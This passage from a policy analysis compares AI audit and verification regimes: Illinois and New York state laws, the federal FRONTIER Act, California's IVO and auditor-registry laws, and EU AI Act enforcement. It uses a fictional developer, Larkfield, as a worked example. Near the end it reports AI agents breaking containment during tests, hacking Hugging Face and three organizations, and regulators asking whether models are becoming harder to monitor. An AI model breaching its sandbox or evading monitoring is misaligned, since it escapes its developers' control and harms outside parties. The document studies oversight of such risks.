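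Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, called the audit an "expensive requirement" for firms with few or no lawyers. The $500 million revenue limit exempts such firms, although Kudon said that this was "not that much money" as AI grows.

A more serious problem is that developers can protect themselves by promising less. The NYU center quotes one developer's commitment that "we may also solicit external expert input". No auditor could find that the company had broken this commitment. Larkfield got into trouble because it promised three weeks. If it had promised "appropriate external testing", the nine days might have passed without comment. Fines for breaking a framework make it more tempting to promise less. The NYU center therefore wants other states to set substantive standards for the frameworks.

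### New York's S10373 and measures in other states

Gounardes's bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), would address several of these gaps by adding a yearly check by a "third party verifier" to the RAISE Act. The verifier would report whether the developer had followed its framework and where the framework needs more clarity and detail for anyone to judge compliance. A promise of "appropriate external testing" would be an obvious candidate for clarification. The verifier would also check the developer's redactions and compare what the developer told the public and officials with the findings.

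| | Illinois SB 315 | New York S10373 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Status | Law; audits begin in January 2028 | Bill in committee |
| Who may do the audit | Any competent firm with no financial interest in the developer | Any verifier with no financial stake until 2029; after that, only verifiers with state accreditation |
| What officials can see | The redacted report | The full report, on request |
| What the public can see | A summary and the redacted report, which the developer publishes within 30 days of receiving the report | A summary, which the verifier publishes within 60 days of completing the report |
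| Maximum penalty | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same |

New York's bill would give officials more information than Illinois does, but the public less. This is better for enforcement, because the Attorney General could see exactly what the verifier found. It is worse for outside researchers, who would have only the summary because the bill exempts the full report from freedom of information requests. A legislature could combine the two approaches by giving officials the full report and the public a redacted one.

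New York would also leave less for the developer and auditor to settle between themselves. By July 2028, a state office would have to write rules on accreditation, the access a developer must grant, and the minimum contents of a report. The office could bar a verifier's staff from working for a frontier developer for a period after they leave. It would review the rules every year as the market and science change.

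None of this is close to becoming law. FastDemocracy's *S 10373* (2026) lists only one action on the bill, its referral to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on 15 May 2026. An identical bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), went to a committee on 29 July. Both belong to the 2025–2026 session, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the measure unless legislators pass it this month. A companion proposal from Gounardes, also in committee, would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026). Together, the two bills would limit a developer's freedom to set lenient standards for its own audit.

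Other states have focused first on auditors rather than developers. According to the Transparency Coalition, Virginia enacted HB 797 in 2026, which directs a state commission to study and recommend legislation for licensing AI auditors. California enacted SB 813, which asks a state agency to convene working groups on standards for verification organizations, and AB 1405, which creates a registry and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting AI audits. Neither state yet requires frontier developers to hire these auditors, but California's registry may affect the Illinois audits, because an auditor who examines a developer's records at a California office may have to register there first.

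## Licensed verifiers who judge whether safeguards are adequate

Compliance auditors check whether a developer has kept its promises, so they cannot catch one that promised too little. Some reformers therefore want private experts to judge whether the safeguards are adequate, and want the government to license those experts so that a developer cannot hire a careless one. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would create a compulsory system of this kind. California enacted a voluntary one in September 2026.

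### A lax promise, kept exactly

Suppose Larkfield, the invented company that cut its outside testing to nine days, has grown into one of the largest developers. Its framework now covers cyberattacks. Before each release, staff have the new model try 100 times to break into a simulated hospital network without human help. If it succeeds at least 50 times, Larkfield will sell it only to customers it has vetted. The next model succeeds 38 times, and Larkfield releases it to everyone.

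The compliance auditor checks whether staff tested the version that went on sale, made all 100 attempts and reported the score honestly. They did, and the score of 38 is below the limit of 50, so Larkfield passes.

An adequacy assessor would ask why Larkfield set the threshold at 50. Real attackers can try more than once, and if the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 38 per cent of the time has a 76 per cent chance of getting in at least once in three attempts (1 − 0.62³ ≈ 0.76). The assessor might call the threshold a serious weakness and recommend lowering it to five. Or she might accept it, perhaps because the simulated network was much easier to enter than a real one, or because hospitals were using the same model to find and repair their own flaws.

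Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, compares the two jobs to marking an essay. A professor can quickly see whether a student has answered the question, but judging the argument takes much longer. That judgment also depends far more on who is marking, so advocates of adequacy assessments consider licensing the assessors very important.

### Regulatory markets

In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. As King summarises it, the government sets the objectives, and licensed private regulators compete to find the best way to achieve them. For instance, a legislature might decide how much risk of a mass-casualty attack the public should bear, and the private regulators would work out which tests and safeguards keep a model within that limit.

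The argument for this division of labour is mostly about expertise and speed. Legislators are badly placed to write technical rules, and their rules quickly become outdated. King expects former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and staff of government safety institutes to found verification firms. These firms could change their tests as models change, without waiting for a new statute. Firms with good records would attract customers, and the government could revoke the licences of those that did shoddy work.

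Fathom, an organization that sponsored California's bill, issued a statement on the day the federal bill was introduced, welcoming it as "the most complete federal framework yet" for independent verification (Fathom, 2026). The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, wrote to legislators that the state should choose outcomes such as safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and that accredited experts should verify whether AI systems achieve them (letter reproduced in California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026).

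The speed of change is a good reason to keep test methods out of statutes. But the government still has to define the outcome clearly enough for officials to notice when a verifier has failed to secure it, which is difficult when the outcome is that a rare disaster doesn't happen.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, first published their ideas in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026)). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft would have had every large frontier developer hire a licensed verifier every six months to check its compliance and whether its safeguards were adequate.

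In July they introduced a shorter bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which separates the two jobs. It uses the same computing threshold as the state laws and reserves adequacy assessments for the very largest frontier developers.

| | Large frontier developer | Very large frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue in the past 36 months | More than $50 million | More than $5 billion |
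| Spending on AI development in the same period | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Yearly compliance audit | Yes | Yes |
| Adequacy assessment by a licensed verifier | No | Yes, with a report at least every six months |

A company has to meet both the revenue and the spending threshold. King, who supports the bill, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion before it earned anything and so escape assessment. He would make meeting either threshold enough. He also objects that officials could raise the computing threshold but not lower it, even if better methods let someone train an equally dangerous model with less computing. Both criticisms are sound, and Congress could fix both problems by changing a few words.

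The compliance audit closely follows the one in Illinois, except that the auditor could also demand access to staff and computer systems. It would begin a year after enactment or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor would compare the company's conduct only with the company's own framework. But a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write minimum requirements for frameworks, and could use them to rule out a threshold like Larkfield's.

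#### Licensing and assessment

Section 5 creates licensed verifiers, which the bill calls "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. An applicant submits a plan that describes its tests and metrics, how it will get deficiencies corrected, how it will keep its methods up to date, and who will do the work. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan is adequate.

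Each very large developer must then retain an IVO to continuously assess its framework, management, monitoring and safeguards. The assessment includes models that only the developer's staff use. The IVO may see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems. The developer may impose narrowly tailored security rules, but the IVO must describe any material limit on its access in its report.

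Suppose Larkfield's IVO finishes a report on 1 March and calls the cyber threshold inadequate.

1. The IVO sends the report to Larkfield and the Under Secretary at the same time.
2. By 15 March, 14 days after receiving the report, Larkfield must tell the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do.
3. Within seven days of that reply, and so by 22 March at the latest, the IVO must sign an opinion on whether Larkfield's response is enough.
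4. By 31 March, 30 days after receiving the report, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary its framework, a summary of the findings and the IVO's opinion. It must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The first step is a large improvement on the Illinois law, because Larkfield could not redact the report before the government read it. If the Under Secretary doubted the findings, she could at any time order another assessment to try to reproduce them. The IVO would also have to send a supplementary report within seven days of concluding that an earlier favourable finding no longer held.

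#### When the developer refuses

If the IVO concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison.

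The bill is much weaker when safeguards are inadequate but no disaster is imminent. A developer faces fines of up to $1 million a day if it fails to hire an IVO, denies it access, misses a deadline or makes material misrepresentations in its response. Rejecting the IVO's recommendations is not a listed violation. Larkfield could reply on time that it intended to keep its threshold at 50, and the IVO could only record its disagreement. The regulations might close this gap, since they must cover "circumstances mandating corrective action". But that phrase appears among the rules for IVOs and may apply only to them.

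Publicity would put some pressure on Larkfield, because few companies would want to publish a signed opinion that their safeguards are inadequate. But a developer that expects a rival to release a similar model next month might accept the embarrassment.

#### Control over the verifiers

The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if it departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, if its methods have become obsolete, or if it lost its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified fails to reach acceptable levels of risk mitigation, unless the IVO had identified the problem, recommended an adequate remedy and been ignored.

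In return, section 5 gives IVOs broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed. People who were seriously injured, or whose family members were killed or seriously injured, could sue only for "willful misconduct", which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that met its obligations and followed the regulations could not legally be found to have committed such misconduct. People who lost only property could not sue the IVO.

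#### Status

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it. In September, Chris Lehane of OpenAI backed parts of the bill, the first time the company had supported a federal mandate for outside assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

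### Can anyone apply the test?

IVOs would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The U.S. House of Representatives text defines these as safeguards adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. With one possible catastrophe, the test in its simplest form is

B > p × L

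where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of the catastrophe and L is the loss it would cause.

Suppose an assessor expects a model to bring $40 billion in benefits, and the catastrophe is an attack that kills 100,000 people. If she values each life at $10 million, L is $1 trillion. At a probability of 0.1 per cent, the expected loss is $1 billion and the model passes easily. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is $50 billion and it fails. The verdict changes at 4 per cent. Nobody has a record of similar attacks from which to estimate the probability, so two careful assessors could easily reach opposite verdicts. They would also have to agree on what a new medicine or a lost job is worth.

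A second problem, which better data would not solve, is that the test compares total benefits with total risk, not the benefit of another safeguard with its cost. At a probability of 1 in 1,000, a $10 million safeguard that halved the risk would prevent $500 million in expected losses. Yet the model passes without it, so the IVO could not call the safeguard necessary to reach an acceptable level of risk. The more useful a model is, the more avoidable risk its developer may leave in place. The developer and its customers may also get most of the benefit, while people who never use the model bear the risk.

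Drug regulators weigh benefits against risks using clinical trials, in which they can count both. An IVO would more likely use indirect measures. For example, it might require a model's safeguards to withstand 500 hours of attempts by skilled testers to get around them. The Under Secretary would have to approve that method as part of the IVO's plan, so much of the real standard would come from the licensing decision rather than the bill's definition. Such a system could be workable, but its verdicts would rest on judgement rather than the calculation that the definition seems to call for.

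### How California's version became voluntary

California's SB 813, whose successive versions are in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), originally included a reward for developers. Senator Jerry McNerney took over a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep records and replaced its text. Under his first version, the Attorney General would designate private bodies, for renewable three-year periods, to certify AI models and applications. A body applying for designation needed a plan to ensure "acceptable mitigation of risk", including risks from cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and models escaping control. Designated bodies could also withdraw certificates.

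Certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. In the next version, legislators reduced this to a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could overcome with enough evidence. Both versions kept certification voluntary but gave developers an incentive to obtain it. They also gave developers a strong reason to look for the least demanding certifier, since the certificate's legal value did not depend on the certifier's rigour.

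Legislators later removed the presumption and proposed a state commission. The commission had until July 2026 to write a minimum standard for compliance with state law and an "advanced safety standard" for systems that went well beyond it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care and transportation. TechNet, an industry group, feared that states would adopt incompatible standards, citing a separate IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut.

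The final law has neither the commission nor the advanced standard. By 1 January 2028, California's Government Operations Agency must set criteria for designating IVOs, including technical expertise and independence from the companies they assess. A company may pay its IVO a reasonable market rate, but the fee may not depend on the result. An IVO must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and any changes in its funding. A court may consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit, but it does not settle the case.

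Nobody has to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January. The law also departs from Hadfield and Clark's idea in a more basic way, because California will designate the verifiers but has not set the outcome they are to verify. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could hold developers to quite different levels of safety.

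Governor Newsom signed SB 813 together with AB 1405, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's bill to register AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The registry comes with standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (CIO Dive), and must be fully working by 1 January 2029 (de Boer, *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*). Registration is the basic requirement for AI auditors, and designation as an IVO is an additional mark of expertise.

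The two laws address a frequent complaint that AI auditors have no common standards. The Assembly committee concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may do them. California has begun to set those rules, which would make it easier to add an audit duty later.

### Verifiers without licences, and evaluators inside companies

Anthropic has moved towards supporting compulsory outside evaluation, but has not consistently supported licensing evaluators. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to aircraft and argued that the government should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards. The company's accompanying framework, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require developers to engage an independent evaluator. The evaluator would publish its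 own review of the developer's risk report and generally be free to criticise the developer, as long as it protected confidential information. The framework also suggested that governments explore licensing evaluators and providing public or pooled funding for them.

The bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, was more modest. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by proving an imminent catastrophic risk in court. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an order first and defend it in court later. This difference could matter more than the lack of a licence requirement when a model is already causing harm.

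Dropping the licence would let evaluators start sooner, and small research groups could take part without a long application. But officials would have no licence to revoke if an evaluator did poor work. Anthropic's June proposal partly made up for this by having evaluators' reasoning published, so that other experts could criticise it. Safety advocates thought the leaked bill was weaker than the main bill before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite a clause overriding some state laws.

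California may take the opposite approach. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill would place "state-assigned embedded evaluators" inside the companies, according to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risks before using a model internally and before releasing it. The state's Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain a serious incident or make a company disclose information about it.

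The duty to accept an evaluator would apply to frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for adequacy assessments works out at about $3.3 billion a year, 33 times as much. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says AB 1 would also lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. He strongly endorses the bill and says it carries out recommendations from the report that Newsom ordered in September.

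An embedded evaluator could learn of a shortened test in time to object, whereas an IVO might hear about it months later. Because the state assigns the evaluators, a developer could not shop around for a lenient one. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions. The state could reduce this risk by moving evaluators between companies.

### Capture and competition to be lenient

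King expects competition to improve verification because developers will avoid an IVO that is slow, incompetent or expensive. But a developer that wants a fast and cheap assessment does not necessarily want a rigorous one, since rigour mainly protects the public, which is not the IVO's customer. Competition could therefore produce IVOs that work quickly, are easy to deal with and seldom find anything wrong.

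The small number of customers makes this worse. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says it covers only a "handful of companies" (Representative Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). An IVO with three clients could lose a third of its income by offending one. Its staff may also have come from those clients, or hope to work for them later, since much of the expertise is there.

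An IVO that approved weak safeguards could lose its licence and so its whole business, while one that recorded the weakness and proposed an adequate remedy would be protected even if the developer did nothing. This gives IVOs a reason to be strict, perhaps even to recommend more than is needed. The incentive will work only if the Under Secretary regularly checks their judgements, because catastrophes are rare and a lenient IVO could keep a clean record for years by luck. The Under Secretary could order repeat assessments, which is the bill's best safeguard against this, but would have no duty to do so. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the market and the independence of IVOs, which should at least reveal whether one firm was winning all the clients.

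Officials would also need enough expertise to tell a sound plan from one that only looks impressive. Regulatory markets reduce the government's technical work, but they leave it with some of the hardest parts. King therefore wants Congress to spend heavily on the testing centre CAISI, even though the bill would not put it in charge of licensing. The earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI.

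Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records that companies make at the time of their decisions. The bill requires developers and IVOs to keep assessment reports and supporting materials for five years, but does not expressly require developers to record safety decisions as they make them. If Larkfield's managers chose 50 in a conversation that nobody wrote down, the IVO would have to rely on the managers' memories.

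### Immunity

Without some protection from liability, a small IVO might be unable to buy insurance against a disaster with billions of dollars in losses, and the best experts might avoid the work. Suing it would also do little for victims, because it could not pay them. The FRONTIER Act leaves victims free to sue the developer, which has far more money and made the decisions. Early versions of SB 813 would instead have protected the developer.

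These are good reasons to limit an IVO's liability, but the bill goes further than they require. It gives immunity to any IVO that had a licence when it made the assessment, even one that negligently misread a crucial test. Congress could instead cap damages at an amount that insurers would cover, or withdraw the immunity for gross negligence. Either change would preserve a reason for IVOs to be careful even when the Under Secretary is not watching them closely.

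### Overriding state law

The sponsors want one national standard to prevent what Obernolte's office calls a "patchwork of state regulations". Their June draft would have put a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that clause, according to King.

The FRONTIER Act is narrower and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases. State attorneys general could opt in to receive federal reports and sue developers for violations. However, the restriction has no expiry date.

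The bill's effect on the laws in California, New York and Illinois is unclear. King takes the clause to cover new state laws. But the bill would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" such obligations, and a court might decide that "new" means any duty that federal law does not already impose. Under either reading, AB 1's provision for embedded evaluators would be at serious risk of being blocked if Congress acted first.

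The timing makes this problem worse, because the bill sets no delay for the restriction on states, while the first compliance audits would come a year or more after enactment. Adequacy assessments would start up to a year after the first IVO able to take on a client received its licence, and would never start if nobody qualified for a licence. Meanwhile, states could lose the power to require their own assessments. Congress could solve this by letting state laws stand until the Under Secretary had received a first IVO report on each very large developer.

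## Inspection by a public authority

Even a licensed verifier is paid by the developers it assesses. Public officials could examine the models instead. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand documents from companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, test those models, order them off the market and fine the companies. Britain's public testing body has no such powers. China requires companies to pass an assessment before they launch a chatbot to the public.

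### The case for public inspectors

In May 2026, before its powers began, the Commission wanted to examine new American models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI offered access to one. Anthropic had met the Commission four or five times without yet discussing access to its models, according to Reuters' *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models* (2026). The Decoder, a technology news site, concluded that EU regulators "depend on AI companies volunteering access". A Commission spokesperson told the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, that the Commission would ensure it had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, if needed, once its powers began in August.

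If a company denies a private auditor access, the auditor can refuse to sign the report, but only a public authority can punish the company. Even private audit schemes therefore rely on a public authority.

Public inspectors also have less to lose by finding fault than verifiers with only a few clients, because their salaries do not depend on the developer and the developer cannot replace them with someone more lenient.

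Government testers can also draw on classified knowledge, such as how weapons work. This is a stronger reason for inspection by national governments than by the Commission, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, whose agencies hold most of that knowledge.

### Staffing, politics and borders

Public authorities struggle to hire people who can test frontier models, since developers want the same people and can pay them far more. The Commission's AI Office had 140 staff before its powers began, 40 of them working on safety, according to Pisonero Hernández of the news service Agence Europe. *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission then added 38 people. That is roughly one new official for each company the Commission sent questions to in August.

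The EU also gained its legal powers before it had the technical capacity to use them fully. In July Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, announced a call to expand the EU's capacity to evaluate models, which she hoped would be operational by 2027 (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Three civil society groups warned EU leaders in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

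An authority that takes no money from developers still answers to politicians. McNeil notes that recent EU fines on American technology companies had irked President Trump, so the Commission may hesitate to fine another while negotiating with Washington on other matters. The Commission wants to build up Europe's own AI industry, which is another reason it may be lenient. A government could also misuse safety inspections to control what models tell people.

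Most of the leading developers are in the United States, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 of the AI Act gives the Commission a right to enter a company's offices. The Commission's main leverage is access to the European market. A developer could avoid much of that leverage by keeping a dangerous model off the market, but this would not protect Europeans if the model escaped or someone stole it.

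### The EU procedure, step by step

The Act's heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the American one for a frontier model. Under Article 55, developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

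Larkfield, the fictional developer that restricts only models that break into a simulated hospital in at least 50 of 100 attempts, would have these duties if it sold a model in Europe. A case against Larkfield could go through five steps.

1. **Alert (Article 90).** A scientific panel advises the AI Office. Agence Europe puts its size at 60 experts. If the panel suspects that Larkfield's model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, it can send the office a reasoned "qualified alert". The Commission can also start a case without one.
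2. **Information request (Article 91).** The Commission demands the test records and the reasons for choosing 50. It must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.
3. **Evaluation (Article 92).** The AI Office can test the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with Larkfield about its internal tests and safeguards before requesting access.
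4. **Measures (Article 93).** The Commission can request better safeguards if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also request that Larkfield restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If Larkfield offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment binding.
5. **Fine (Article 101).** The Commission sends Larkfield its preliminary findings and considers the reply before it decides.

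Faisal (2026) reports in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* that the maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of yearly worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with turnover above €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, about a hundred times the largest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

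The Commission can fine a developer for refusing access or ignoring a requested measure as well as for breaking the underlying duties. This closes the gap in the FRONTIER Act, under which Larkfield could answer its verifier on time and keep its threshold at 50. But the Commission would still have to show that the threshold was inadequate, and the AI Act does not define how much risk is too much. Officials would have to make the same difficult judgement as a licensed verifier, though they would have more power to act on it and a court could review the result.

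According to the European Commission, developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

### What access the Commission may demand

Article 92 mentions access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". An API is the channel customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is much more specific. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

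Under Article 2 of the regulation, the Commission may request:

- access to the weights and source code;
- access to the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while testers interact with it;
- every level of access that the developer gives its own employees, and possibly more.

The access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not demand a model's weights just to check whether a form was complete. Its decision must specify the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It may also set a minimum connection speed, because a developer could otherwise provide access that is too slow for a large set of tests.

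The Commission may require the developer to disable any logging of what the testers do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and train its next model to answer them well. The draft regulation would have let the Commission require developers to "disable and remove" such logging, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*. The final text has only "disable".

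The final regulation also gives developers at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, up from 14 in the draft. Their answer may run to 50 pages, plus annexes. These changes help developers a little, but the regulation keeps the draft's broad list of access powers.

The regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it formally opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent violation of the AI Act. Such an order could keep a model off the market. A developer might challenge it in court, because the AI Act required the Commission to write procedures for evaluations and fines, and ordering interim measures looks more like a new power. In ordinary cases, the Commission has five years from the violation to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

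#### Choosing outside experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to run an evaluation on its behalf. It can recruit them directly from the scientific panel, through the EU's ordinary procurement rules, or through an open call, which may produce a standing list for later cases.

When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's earlier appointments by the Commission and any contracts with the developer under evaluation or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave few candidates, since many of the best evaluators have worked for developers, but without one, much will depend on how officials use their discretion.

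Experts must declare their interests, keep secrets and maintain adequate information security. Larkfield could object to an expert in writing but could not veto the appointment. The Commission may dismiss the expert if the objection clearly proves that the expert lacks independence or competence.

### External evaluations under the Code of Practice

The duty to hire an outside evaluator comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act. Independent experts drafted the Code for the Commission in 2025, and companies choose whether to sign it. Signatories can use it to demonstrate that they comply with the Act, while other companies must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

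Before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk, both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators must test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience of testing models and sound information security. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time, and may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without permission. Any reports the evaluators write go to the AI Office as part of the signatory's wider report on the model.

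Under one of two exceptions, a developer can skip the external evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one that has been through the full process. The developer must foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and the model must score no higher than the earlier one on quick tests of the relevant abilities. Larkfield could use this exception for a smaller and cheaper version of an existing model, but not for one that had become much better at hacking.

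The second exception applies when a developer has searched early and still cannot find a qualified evaluator. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of such a search. The developer must then count the missing evaluation as an added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it also rewards a developer that offers terms no good evaluator would accept. The AI Office could limit this problem by defining who is qualified, and the European Commission has invited experts to a workshop to develop qualification requirements.

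Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the signatories on the Commission's first list in August 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, as PPC Land reported at the time, and the main Chinese developers were also missing from the list. The Commission can still inspect companies that did not sign, but it cannot hold them to the Code's duty to hire outside evaluators.

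### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission used its new powers within weeks. By 26 August it had sent information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, according to Borak (2026) of MLex. The questions concerned safety, security and training methods, and Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that they covered copyright. Virkkunen later said the requests dealt with external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

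OpenAI and Anthropic soon received closer attention. OpenAI had disclosed its agents' hack of Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had then disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Both had told the Commission before the public learned of the incidents, according to Euronext. They then voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

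The scientific panel contributed some of the questions. The companies had to list every time a model had breached containment, say whether this had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed since (European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*). Uuk reports that officials also asked whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. An auditor checking whether a developer follows its own framework might never have asked this, since few developers would promise to answer it.

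On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, the proceedings could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore not yet used its power to test either company's models or its broad rights of access.

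### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Both incidents happened during testing, which may be the companies' best defence. Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they are "placed on the market or put into service". Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face hack probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules, because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. He reads the duty to report serious incidents as applying only to developers whose models are already on the market.

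Virkkunen thinks the existing rules are adequate for dealing with rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). Several arguments support her view.

One argument is that a developer's duties begin long before it releases a model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that the Code requires signatories to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. Under the Commission's guidelines, that life begins at the start of the large pre-training run. Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report suggests that officials may use this argument to treat the escapes as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The argument works well if the developer later sells the model in Europe, because an escape during testing is then evidence that the developer managed the model's risks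 badly. If the developer never releases the model, it is harder to say which duty applied.

Pistillo contends that a developer puts an AI system "into service" when it deploys the system internally in the EU, which would end the exemption for testing. He also argues that the separate exemption for scientific research covers only models built and used solely for that purpose. Both points could matter a great deal as developers use unreleased models to write code and build successor models. They are less useful for the summer's incidents, because a company testing a model's capabilities has not necessarily put it into service.

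Part of the dispute could also depend on when the models were released. Article 2(8) covers only activity before a model reaches the market, so it would not protect a test of a Claude model that Anthropic was already selling in Europe.

Küsters's reading of the text is the more natural one for an unreleased model. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for asking what the escapes revealed about how each company manages the risks of models it already sells. But a legal basis for questioning these two companies would not solve the underlying problem, which is that developers run many of their most dangerous tests before release. Küsters points out that aviation has independent investigators who examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. California's law addresses part of the problem by covering the risks of internal use.

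### Britain's tests by agreement

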